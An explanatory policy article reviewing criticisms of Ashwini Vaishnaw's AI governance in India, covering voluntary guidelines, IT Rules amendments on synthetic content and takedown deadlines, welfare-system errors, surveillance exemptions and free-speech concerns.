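# Criticisms of Ashwini Vaishnaw's approach to AI governance and safety

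## What is Vaishnaw's approach to AI, and what reasons has he given for it?

Ashwini Vaishnaw is the Indian minister in charge of national policy on artificial intelligence. He heads the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and the ministries of railways and of information and broadcasting. He held all three posts in December 2024 (Storyboard18, *MIB's Ashwini Vaishnaw open to new laws for Social Media Accountability*, 2024) and still held them in October 2026 (Mathrubhumi, 2026). For years he maintained that India could manage AI with existing laws, voluntary guidelines and technical tools such as detectors for deepfakes (audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to pass for real). Since June 2026 he has called for a dedicated AI law, though in October he still said that legislation alone could not govern AI (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations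 next month*, 2026).

Critics of this record mainly charge that it leaves people without binding protection, that the rules India does enforce endanger free speech, and that it neglected the risks of the most capable models. Many of them criticize "the government" as a whole without distinguishing who did what. Vaishnaw signs some replies to Parliament himself. MeitY's ministers of state, who are junior ministers, answer others and announce policy in their own words. Rajeev Chandrasekhar held that post in 2023 and Jitin Prasada later. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, is its senior civil servant. Vaishnaw does not run the Ministry of Home Affairs, which handles policing and cybercrime, so takedown demands from its officials are not his actions, even when they rely on a law that MeitY administers.

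Vaishnaw's information and broadcasting post matters mostly to the argument about speech. MeitY writes the rules for online platforms, and the information and broadcasting ministry uses part of those rules to block online content, as ministers' answers in SFLC.in's *A Compilation of Parliamentary Questions during Monsoon Session 2023* show. Those answers predate Vaishnaw's time at that ministry. Since he took it over, he has been responsible for both drafting the rules and enforcing some of them. Two ministers, even from the same cabinet, would be at least a weak check on each other.

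### Statutes, rules, advisories and guidelines

Much of the dispute turns on what kind of document the government used. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) | Parliament | Yes | The penalty or liability that the statute sets |
| Rules under a statute, such as the 2021 rules under the IT Act (IT Rules) | The central government, using power that the statute gives it | Yes, within the limits of the statute | For online platforms, chiefly the loss of safe harbour |
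| Advisory | A ministry | Lawyers and companies dispute this | No penalty of its own, though the ministry may treat a refusal as a breach of the rules behind it |
| Voluntary guideline | A ministry or an expert committee | No | Nothing in law; perhaps a loss of reputation or of official incentives |

The government must publish a rule and lay it before Parliament, and a court can strike the rule down if it goes further than the statute allows. A ministry can issue an advisory without any of that, and can change it just as fast. In 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling companies to get explicit permission before releasing certain AI models, then dropped the demand in a second advisory. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* welcomed the reversal.

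Safe harbour is the protection that Section 79 of the IT Act gives to intermediaries, which are services that carry or host other people's content. Suppose a user uploads a deepfake of an actor to a video site that did not make or alter the clip. If the site meets its duties under the IT Rules, including prompt removal of prohibited material, the actor can pursue the uploader but not the site. If the site neglects those duties, it loses safe harbour. In a written answer to the upper house of Parliament on 6 December 2024, published as Rajya Sabha's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw said that an intermediary that fails in its obligations faces action or prosecution under whatever existing law applies. Losing safe harbour therefore only exposes the site to liability, and someone still has to show that the clip broke another law and that the site shares the blame.

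Section 79 may not protect the company whose AI tool *generated* the clip, because it covers services that do not start a transmission, choose its recipients or modify its contents. In *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) thought this immunity would not cover many systems that generate or modify content. They recommended amending the IT Act to clarify how the law classifies such systems and who is liable for them.

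### From the 2023 reply to Davos

Vaishnaw's best-known statement on regulating AI is a written reply of 5 April 2023 to the Lok Sabha, the lower house. He wrote that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI in the country, as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. The reply covers only what the government was considering at that moment, and it refers to the growth of AI, not every use of it. That makes it a little narrower than a refusal to regulate AI at all, which is how people often summarize it. Vaishnaw also acknowledged the risks of bias and discrimination in decisions, violations of privacy, opaque systems and uncertainty over who answers for harm, and said that government agencies had begun work on standards and best practices. The question came from the MP Shyam Singh Yadav, a few days after Sridhar Vembu,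 head of the software company Zoho, had urged the government to regulate AI, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*.

Two months later Chandrasekhar said that India would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm", while MeitY was planning the Digital India Act. EastMojo's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called this a U-turn. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, wrote that the government had "oscillated" since 2022 between a hands-off stance and a more interventionist one. Some of that swing came from different speakers. Vaishnaw made the statement about no law, his junior minister Chandrasekhar made the one about user harm, and the ministry issued the 2024 demand for permission. This only partly defends Vaishnaw, since he headed MeitY throughout and could have settled which position was policy.

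By December 2024 his own position had softened. That month he was asked in the upper house whether the government planned an AI law and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw answered all five parts of the question together without saying yes or no, and pointed to the IT Rules, the 2023 data protection law and an advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. He was more direct in the lower house the same month, saying the government was "open to the idea" of a new law but that it would take a "lot of consensus", as Business Standard reported in *Modi govt believes in democratising technology*.

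Vaishnaw gave his fullest defence of waiting to regulate in September 2025, when NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, launched two reports on technology. He said that "technology should be allowed to evolve first" and that "regulatory structures can follow", according to Zee Business's *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. He added that India would lean towards innovation where it conflicted with regulation. He said Europe and other regions treat safety as a legal problem, "believing a law will ensure safety", whereas India had set up its AI Safety Institute as a network of institutions, each working on a particular technical problem. His example was a team at IIT Jodhpur, an engineering institute, that was building deepfake detectors.

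He made the same case at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, on a panel titled "AI Power Play, No Referees", according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). He said regulation needed a "techno-legal" approach and not just standalone laws. The state broadcaster's News On AIR, in *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026), listed the tools he had in mind: ways to reduce bias, deepfake detection accurate enough to withstand a judge's scrutiny, and "unlearning", which removes the effect of chosen data from a model before it goes into use.

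Vaishnaw also made his fullest economic argument at Davos, where he argued that India gains more from using AI across the economy than from building the largest models. He said models with 20 to 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, can handle "95% of the work" that creates economic value, as Outlook Business reported in *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF's 'Second-Tier' AI Country Remark on India*. In the government's release, which The Manufacturing Frontier reposted as *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), the figure is nearly 95 per cent of AI *use cases*. These are different quantities, since a small share of uses could account for a large share of the value, or of the danger, so the figure is better read as a statement of priorities than as a measurement.

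### What "techno-legal" means, and how far the reasons go

The policy documents define the term more exactly than the minister's speeches do. An earlier draft report for MeitY described legal regimes "supplemented with appropriate technology layers", a phrase quoted in Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*. Ravindran and colleagues later defined the approach as building legal requirements into a system's design so that the system enforces them automatically. Their worked example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which India first used in finance. Personal data moves between organisations only with a consent token, a digital record of permission, so compliance does not depend on an inspector finding a breach afterwards.

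The committee wanted to extend this to the data developers use to train AI. It acknowledged that privacy tools can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, and that controlling training data does little to control how people use the finished model. More generally, it recommended using techno-legal measures to support law and policy where a clear regulatory objective already exists.

Vaishnaw's favourite example, the deepfake detector, fits that definition only loosely because it supplies evidence rather than enforcing anything. A court that accepts the evidence still needs a law that sets out what the maker of the clip, or the site that hosted it, must do. A techno-legal approach therefore doesn't settle what the law should require, which is the question his critics keep raising.

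His reasons also support different conclusions. The claim that technology should evolve first is about timing, and it weakens as the technology spreads. The preference for innovation is a judgement about priorities, which people can reject without disputing any facts. The claim that a law alone does not make AI safe is probably the most widely shared, but it is not an argument against having a law. Patel (2026), in *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*, reported that he spoke at Davos of combining robust legislation with Indian-made technical tools. In 2023 he had told Parliament that no law was under consideration, but at Davos he objected only that law is not enough. That later view is consistent with calling for an AI law, which is roughly what he went on to do.

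### The Guidelines of November 2025

The fullest written version of the approach is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (the Guidelines), which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. Vaishnaw did not write them, but they were his ministry's policy and match what he had been saying in public. MeitY appointed the drafting committee in July 2025 under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, and the committee worked from an earlier draft that had drawn more than 2,500 public submissions. Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, unveiled the Guidelines and wrote the preface, and Krishnan wrote the foreword. The official announcement, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), does not mention Vaishnaw. Krishnan said on the day of the release that the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible".

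The committee adapted seven principles, or *sutras*, from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India:

- Trust is the Foundation
- People First, which includes human oversight
- Innovation over Restraint
- Fairness and Equity
- Accountability
- Understandable by Design
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

Critics tend to focus on the third principle. Its full text gives responsible innovation priority over "cautionary restraint" only when all other things are equal. This is milder than the minister's own position in September 2025, which was that innovation should prevail whenever the two conflicted.

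The committee also said that a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. It preferred to govern uses of AI through the regulators of each sector, such as the Reserve Bank in finance, rather than regulate the underlying technology. It also called for an urgent review of existing laws to find gaps. For example, it wanted the law against prenatal sex selection checked because an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. The committee proposed voluntary commitments in the short term, followed by amendments to existing laws, and new laws for emerging risks in the long term. It suggested that some voluntary measures might later become mandatory.

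Prasada gave a firmer account in December 2025, saying in a reply published by the Press Information Bureau (2025) that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The Guidelines are voluntary and cannot disallow anything, so this assurance depends on the sector regulators, which the same reply left in charge of enforcement. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer from February 2026, instead places the "enforcement backbone" for AI-related harms in the IT Rules and their amendments, which by then covered AI-generated content.

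The committee also recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it, and its members would include regulators such as the Reserve Bank, the competition authority and the Data Protection Board. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the existing IndiaAI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards.

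MeitY set up the first two bodies in April 2026 and changed the design of the main one. MeitY's secretary chairs the expert committee. Vaishnaw chairs the main body, now the AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates the policy. Prasada is his deputy there, and the Principal Scientific Adviser is an ordinary member. The sector regulators have no seats, although the Guidelines rely on them to enforce the law against AI harms. Nadkarni noted in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that leaving them out had raised doubts about how complete the arrangement was.

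## Do India's guidelines and existing laws protect people from harm by AI?

The Guidelines are voluntary, so binding protection has to come from laws that Parliament mostly passed to address other problems. Critics see large gaps in those laws, above all where the state uses AI on people who cannot refuse it.

### The Internet Freedom Foundation's objections

In *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, published in The Wire in November 2025, the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group in New Delhi, argued that the principle of "Innovation over Restraint" amounts to a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain or face competing interests. Suppose a state government wants to use software to flag welfare claims as fraudulent, and nobody knows how often the software is wrong. A precautionary regulator would hold it back until someone had tested it.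 Under the presumption IFF describes, the government would start using the software and the regulator would wait for complaints. IFF fears that people who depend on the state for essentials would become test subjects.

IFF overstates the principle, which applies only when all other things are equal. They hardly are when an untested system is used to decide who gets food. But the *India AI Governance Guidelines* don't say who should judge when things are equal. They also call for a risk framework "based on empirical evidence of harm" and advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes". Such evidence mostly comes after people have been harmed, so IFF is probably right about how officials would behave.

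IFF also objects to the guidelines' approach to accountability, under which companies would adopt voluntary commitments, publish impact assessments or the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and accept scrutiny from the public and their peers. According to IFF in The Wire, MeitY would consider making some of these measures mandatory only if they proved inadequate over the next 9 to 12 months. In its overview, the committee gives no date and says only that this may happen "as the industry matures". Counting from the guidelines' release, the period IFF described ended in early November 2026, and by then Vaishnaw was already talking about a law.

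The record of voluntary commitments elsewhere is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* cites a 2024 review of AI companies' pledges to the White House, which found that red-teaming and watermarking had spread but that the pledges had done little to protect consumers or prevent the use of personal data without consent. The article argues that such commitments need supporting conditions, starting with a competitive market in which companies that behave badly lose customers. Competition might push a bank to fix a harmful chatbot, but it doesn't help people claiming welfare, because they can't switch to another government.

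IFF also complains that the committee treated unfairness as an ethical failure rather than a breach of fundamental rights. IFF wanted AI governance to rest on Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the Constitution, which protect equality, freedoms such as speech, and personal liberty, including privacy. Legally, this is its weakest objection, because a guideline cannot remove a constitutional right by leaving it out, and people can still petition a High Court. The omission may matter more in practice, since an official who thinks of fairness as a design goal is less likely to see an unfair result as unlawful.

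IFF's last objection is that the oversight bodies are closely tied to MeitY and lack statutory independence, guaranteed resources and clear power to halt a harmful deployment. The criticism is stronger now that Vaishnaw, rather than the Principal Scientific Adviser, chairs the main body coordinating oversight, because he is also the minister who promotes AI adoption.

Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, was more dismissive. He argued that the committee said little of substance about liability. It suggested graded penalties while warning that accountability must not stifle innovation. He also noted how closely the committee tied AI to existing state infrastructure, including Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and UPI, the payment network. Hundreds of millions of people use Aadhaar, many because they need it to claim benefits, so a fault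 in an AI tool attached to it would reach people who never chose to use AI.

### A refused ration

IFF points out that people can already lose their food rations when a biometric match fails. For example, a machine in a ration shop may reject a labourer because her fingerprints have worn down and no longer match her Aadhaar record, and the shopkeeper then sends her home. Notice of the decision, an explanation, a review by a person, and a remedy would help her.

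She has the best claim to the last two. The National Food Security Act, 2013 makes the ration a legal entitlement, and if the state doesn't supply it, Section 8 entitles her to an allowance instead. She can complain to a district grievance officer and appeal to a state food commission. An official who fails, without reasonable cause, to provide the relief the district officer recommends can be fined up to 5,000 rupees. All of this applies whether a person or a machine turned her away, so it is a good example of what the government means when it says existing law already covers AI. But she has to start the process herself, without food, and will probably lose a day's wages doing so.

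Notice and explanation are harder to get. She knows that the machine rejected her, but the complaint procedure gives her no right to learn why, or how often the same thing happens to others. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 doesn't help much either. It usefully requires organisations to keep data accurate when they are likely to use it for a decision about someone. But its rights to see and correct personal data, in Sections 11 and 12, belong to people who consented to the processing. Section 7 lets the state use data from certain official databases to provide benefits without asking for consent, so she may not have those rights. The Act contains no right to an explanation of an automated decision. According to Nadkarni, it doesn't take full effect until 13 May 2027.

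A system is worse for claimants when they can't see it fail, as the labourer at the shop can. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) recounts the case of a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice. Samagra Vedika, which the state of Telangana uses to combine official records, had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The error occurred in a database before anyone spoke to her, and officials accepted the result. Thousands of families lost their rations in the same way and had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify.

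Indian courts generally expect officials to hear people before taking away a benefit, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to check cancelled ration cards in the field. Pattanaik's claim that no law required an official to look again is therefore a little too strong. But the order came only after a lawsuit, and many families had by then gone years without the card. The law lacks a duty to check before a family's rice is cut off.

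Vaishnaw built neither system. Samagra Vedika belongs to a state government, and another central ministry runs food distribution, so it would be unfair to blame him for the widow's lost ration. But the authority that operates Aadhaar comes under his ministry, MeitY, and so do the Guidelines, which encourage agencies to combine Aadhaar with AI. It is therefore reasonable to ask why the ministry's framework put no general duty on public bodies. IFF had asked for special obligations on the state. It says the committee left out public registers of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, a right to a human alternative for essential services, and a dedicated ombudsman or tribunal. The committee instead encouraged public agencies, along with everyone else, to set up grievance procedures and give understandable explanations.

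### Surveillance and the right to know

People misidentified by facial recognition may never learn of it, so a complaint procedure is of little use to them. Sinha objected that the committee gave facial recognition in public services "a wide berth" and became specific only about deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject. IFF campaigns against live facial recognition in public spaces and against profiling by caste.

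Delhi's police answer to the Ministry of Home Affairs, not to Vaishnaw. In 2022, in reply to an information request, they told IFF that they treated facial images with more than 80 per cent similarity as a positive match. That figure measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. If police compare one blurred image with a very large set of photographs, several strangers may pass the threshold.

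The data protection act does little about this. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body from the Act on grounds such as security and public order. A separate exemption lifts most duties and rights when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect or investigate offences. When an MP asked whether India had any independent audit bodies to monitor AI-based data processing, Prasada, Vaishnaw's junior minister, cited the Act and its rules. The Act requires independent auditors only for organisations that the government designates as "significant", and the exemption for investigating offences lifts that requirement too.

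Anyone can request more information under the Right to Information Act, 2005, but the data protection act has given officials broader grounds to refuse. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it had no bearing on public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. They can now withhold information simply because it is personal, although a separate clause still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. IFF argues in The Wire that this has weakened access to information, especially where private contractors run public systems.

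The new limit on information requests makes it easier for officials to refuse requests for personal information, such as a list of the households that a system struck off the rolls. An error rate isn't personal information, so an official would need some other ground to withhold it, such as a contractor's trade secrets. A private non-profit runs Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to let passengers through airports, and IFF reports that the information law doesn't cover it at all. The new limit took effect in November 2025, but people must wait until May 2027 for most of the rights that the same Act gives them over their own data.

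### The replies

The government's main reply is that existing laws already apply, and in some fields they clearly do. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court used ordinary law to set aside the orders of two company law tribunals because the orders relied on fake precedents generated by AI, as Nadkarni reported. Finance also supports the government's case. In June the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, which covers both AI that banks buy and AI that they build. This is roughly how the Guidelines should work, with a regulator that knows its industry and has power over it.

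Welfare offices and police forces have no regulator equivalent to the Reserve Bank. The committee acknowledged that India's regulators have limited capacity and that no single regulator is responsible for emerging technologies. How existing law applies is not always clear either. During the parliamentary session of July and August 2026, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether generative AI services and chatbots count as intermediaries and can claim safe harbour. According to Nadkarni, Prasada replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. That may well be correct, but the committee had asked months earlier for an amendment to settle the question.

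Prasada's assurance that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted use of high-risk systems also looks weaker in its full context. In the same answer, published in Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he explains that the Guidelines set up no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies by statute, and leave the work to existing laws and sector regulators. IFF had made nearly the same factual point in a complaint three weeks earlier, though it and the government disagree about whether this is a defect.

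The government also argues that early rules could hold back innovation, and the committee wanted to avoid burdensome regulation while the industry was young. This is a serious concern for start-ups, because compliance costs are hardest on companies with few staff. The argument is much less persuasive for the state's own systems. Requiring a ration office to give reasons and check by hand before it cancels a card would take staff time and reduce the savings from catching fraud, but it would not prevent anyone from developing language models.

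The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to AI laws on different grounds, arguing that many supposed harms of AI are common to digital technology in general. The Telangana case supports this, since Samagra Vedika matched names across databases and a clerk with a few spreadsheets could have made the same mistake. A law that applied only to "AI" might not cover the widow's case, depending on how Parliament defined the term. This seems a weak argument for having no duties, but a good one for writing them around automated decisions, whatever software makes them.

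### From "not needed at this stage" to a promised law

The first sign of a change came in April 2026, when *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the new AI Governance and Economic Group was set to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots. On 11 June Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law, saying the world of AI was "very different" from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. The difference was just as large in 2023, when he told Parliament that he was not considering a law, so the age of the IT Act cannot by itself explain the change.

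Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, followed on 3 July, saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said his ministry could prepare a draft, but he could not comment on when a law would emerge. But he maintained that existing law had been "adequate in addressing our initial concerns", as quoted in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). On 9 July he said that the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

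Later that month Krishnan came closer to giving a reason when he said that the United States had been the loudest voice against regulating AI and was now regulating access to some of the most advanced models. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that he wanted guardrails "that AI platforms must follow" without stifling innovation.

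On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper focused on safety within a month, and said industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to Prokerala. On 23 October he went further and said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The paper was now due in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change or set out any draft obligations.

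The month ended on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) placed the delay amid global concerns over AI and encryption. New developments can be a sensible reason to rewrite a paper, but they are a weaker reason to delay the parts about welfare and policing, where the problems are years old and do not depend on the latest models.

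Vaishnaw now accepts that India needs a law, which is a substantial concession because his ministry's Guidelines had said it did not need one "at this stage". That phrase left him room to change his mind, as did his remark in 2024 that he was open to the idea. A law would also address one of Pattanaik's complaints, that a single ministry can easily issue or reverse rules under the IT Act because they don't need a vote in Parliament.

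Pattanaik's main demand is that the law hold the state to the same standard as business, and neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan has made a definite concession on this. The April plan concerned AI companies, Krishnan spoke of platforms, and Vaishnaw put the main responsibility on industry. According to EconoTimes, the sectors Vaishnaw listed as adopting AI quickly were banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance. He did say, though, that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses, which could include their use in a ration office. Nadkarni reported that ministries have sent in about 762 suggestions for where to apply AI, so the state's own use of it is likely to grow. A new statute might not bind the government, since Parliament wrote exemptions for the state into the data protection act.

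## Do the IT Rules and ministry advisories threaten free speech?

The government has been much quicker to bind online platforms than to bind itself. People who find India's AI policy too weak often find its rules on online content too strong, and IFF makes both complaints. Someone can consistently want more law on the government's use of AI and less official power over online speech. For example, the Guidelines put no binding duty on a welfare office that uses AI to judge a claimant, but if the claimant posts a video mocking the office, a senior police officer can demand that the platform remove it within three hours.

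### The 2024 demand for permission

The first episode began when Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Chandrasekhar, then Vaishnaw's junior minister, called the answer a direct violation of the IT Rules and the criminal law. On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, MeitY sent platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The advisory required platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to prevent "any bias or discrimination", label the models as fallible and report back within 15 days.

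The advisory's heading cites the IT Act and the IT Rules, and one paragraph relies on Rule 3(1)(b), which lists the content that platforms must keep users from posting, but MeitY cited no provision for the permission requirement. Sinha (2024) made this objection within days in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, adding that advisories have no statutory force and that no law defines "undertested" or "unreliable". The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) raised the fear of a new "license raj", a reference to India's old system of business permits, and doubted that the IT Rules cover AI models.

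The critics seem right on the law. But a company could not safely ignore the advisory, because MeitY warned of prosecution for breaches of the Act and the rules. A month earlier, the government had told the upper house, in a written answer published by Rajya Sabha (2024), that platforms would breach the IT Rules if they failed to follow its December 2023 advisory on deepfakes.

On 4 March Vaishnaw defended the advisory, saying it was not a "regulatory framework" but advice to "test your model before launching" (The Wire, 2024). He complained that "some people came and said sorry we didn't test the model enough", apparently meaning Google, and said that healthcare and agriculture platforms were exempt, according to Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*. Chandrasekhar exempted start-ups the same day and described permission as an "insurance policy" against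 consumer lawsuits. None of these exemptions appears in the advisory. Sinha asked which law allowed the government to sell such insurance, and why start-ups should go without it.

Vaishnaw's point about testing is reasonable, but MeitY had not described any test for a model to pass. A company would have been asking officials for approval shortly after a minister publicly condemned a chatbot's answer about the prime minister.

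On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement, and sent it to eight large social media companies, as Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the reversal as a sign of agility. Advisories are also easy to reverse because they require no consultation.

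### Labels, metadata and a shorter deadline

MeitY did consult on its next step. In October 2025 it published draft rules on "synthetically generated information", meaning content created or altered by computer so that it appears authentic. IFF called the draft "well-intentioned but dangerously expansive", according to *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*, a summary by the civil society project CADE. IFF accepted that the government had good reason to act against non-consensual intimate images and election manipulation, but thought the definition would catch satire, parody, remixes and harmless edits. Labels would have had to cover at least 10 per cent of an image or video, which IFF called compelled speech. It also said that people with bad intentions would not comply.

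The final rules, which MeitY notified on 10 February 2026 and which took effect on 20 February, address part of this. Content now counts as synthetic only if it both appears real and shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to mistake for the real thing. A cartoon of a minister with a donkey's head falls outside that definition. MeitY also replaced the 10 per cent label with a "prominent" one and excluded routine edits, subtitles and illustrative teaching material. It explained in published answers that "not every AI-assisted creation or editing" qualifies, as ThePrint reported. Those answers, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, do not list satire among the exclusions and have no legal force.

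Most of the requirements survived. Services that generate synthetic content must label it and embed permanent metadata that identifies its origin, and they may not let users remove either. Before publishing a post, large social media platforms must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic and check the answer with technical tools. Some synthetic content is forbidden even with a label, including sexual abuse material, forged documents and deceptive impersonation.

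The final rules also shortened the deadlines for removing content, whether or not it was AI-generated. The October draft had not proposed this change, so the public had no chance to comment on what became the most disputed part of the rules.

| What starts the clock | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
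| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint from a user | 15 days | 7 days |

Singh (2026) reported in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that officials said 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. MeitY can also point to a separate amendment, in force since 15 November 2025, which it presented as making official takedowns "transparent, proportionate and accountable" (Digital India). Officials must now give reasons for a takedown, and a police officer who requests one must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general. These are real improvements, but they only restrain the officials who send takedown notices and don't help platforms, which have three hours to respond.

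### A satirical video at night

Suppose a comedian posts a satirical AI video with a state chief minister's realistic face and cloned voice, and labels it as AI-generated. If a supporter of the minister reports it, the platform has 36 hours or seven days to deal with the complaint, depending on what it alleges. The report does not trigger the three-hour deadline, although many headlines about the rules suggest it would.

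If a police officer sends a platform a notice at 1 a.m. stating that a video is unlawful, the platform has until 4 a.m. to act. Its night staff must check that the notice is genuine, that the officer has the authority to send it, and that it gives reasons and identifies the video. They hardly need to consider whether the video is satire unless they want to refuse, because the notice itself triggers the duty to act.

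If the platform refuses to remove the video and a court later sides with the police, it has lost safe harbour for that video and may be held liable alongside the comedian. Removing the video carries almost no risk. MeitY has confirmed in its published answers that a platform keeps its safe harbour when it removes content in compliance with the rules, and losing one video makes no difference to a company that hosts billions. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise removing the video, even if it was probably lawful.

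The chief minister could also file a complaint himself, saying that the video impersonates him. The platform would then have two hours to act, and no official would have to give reasons. In this case, the night staff would have to judge whether a labelled parody counts as impersonation. The label is a good argument that nobody was deceived, but the platform would bear the risk of relying on it.

The comedian can complain to the platform's grievance officer, who has seven days to respond, and then appeal to a committee that the central government appoints. Another option is to petition a High Court. These remedies are harder to use for someone who has not seen the notice. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reported that officials were making platforms take down posts with little transparency or legal recourse. Even a successful petition would probably take weeks, and the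 public would have lost interest in the leaflets by then.

### Vaishnaw's case, and the victims'

Vaishnaw argues for strict rules because deepfakes deceive people. "People believe them", he said in October 2026, and "get lured into doing wrong things and believing wrong things", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He said deepfakes were improving so fast that people increasingly struggled to tell them from genuine recordings, and he wanted industry to take the primary responsibility. Only the platforms can stop a video from spreading in its first hours, so it is hard to see who else could take that responsibility.

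Court cases support Vaishnaw on the need for fast takedowns. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down fake videos in which the head of the National Stock Exchange appeared to recommend shares. In September 2025 the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan went to the Delhi High Court over AI-generated material that included sexual images, and the court gave Google and others 72 hours to remove the links she had identified. Rai Bachchan is famous and could afford to sue, but a student whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her usually can't, and even three days would be much too long for her to wait. *Regulation By Injunction* (Verma and Luthra, 2026) describes how cloned voices and fabricated videos reached the courts before Indian law had fully settled how to govern AI.

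However, these cases best support the two-hour rule, which a victim can use without involving the police. They give less support to the three-hour rule for official notices, which an officer can invoke over any content that some law forbids, including political speech that has harmed no private person. MeitY could have kept the short limit for intimate images, fraud and impersonation and left the limit at 36 hours for everything else. Its officials' point about viral posts also applies to riot rumours, so a short limit would make sense for incitement too, but it is much harder to justify for an insult to a politician.

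### The draft that would have made advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed another set of amendments and gave the public about 15 days to comment. A new Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to follow any written direction from MeitY about their duties, including advisories and guidelines, and would make compliance a condition of safe harbour. This would have settled the old argument over whether advisories are binding in the ministry's favour.

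IFF said the proposals "smack of digital authoritarianism", in a statement reprinted in NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026). It argued that MeitY cannot use rules to give itself powers that Parliament did not put in the IT Act. MeitY had described the changes as "clarificatory and procedural", and the draft does contain limits that IFF plays down. Every advisory would have to name its legal basis and stay consistent with the Act. The permission demand of March 2024 would probably have failed that test, but a platform could have found out only by refusing the demand and risking its safe harbour. IFF also noted that the draft did not require MeitY to publish its advisories, so outsiders might never learn of the ones they could challenge.

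The draft would also have extended the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's oversight of digital news publishers to news and current affairs posted by ordinary users. The ministry oversees publishers through a committee of officials from several ministries, and it can order content blocked. Under the draft, the ministry could also have referred matters to the committee without waiting for a complaint. The existing definition of news includes "noteworthy content" about recent social, political, economic or cultural events, which covers much of what people post.

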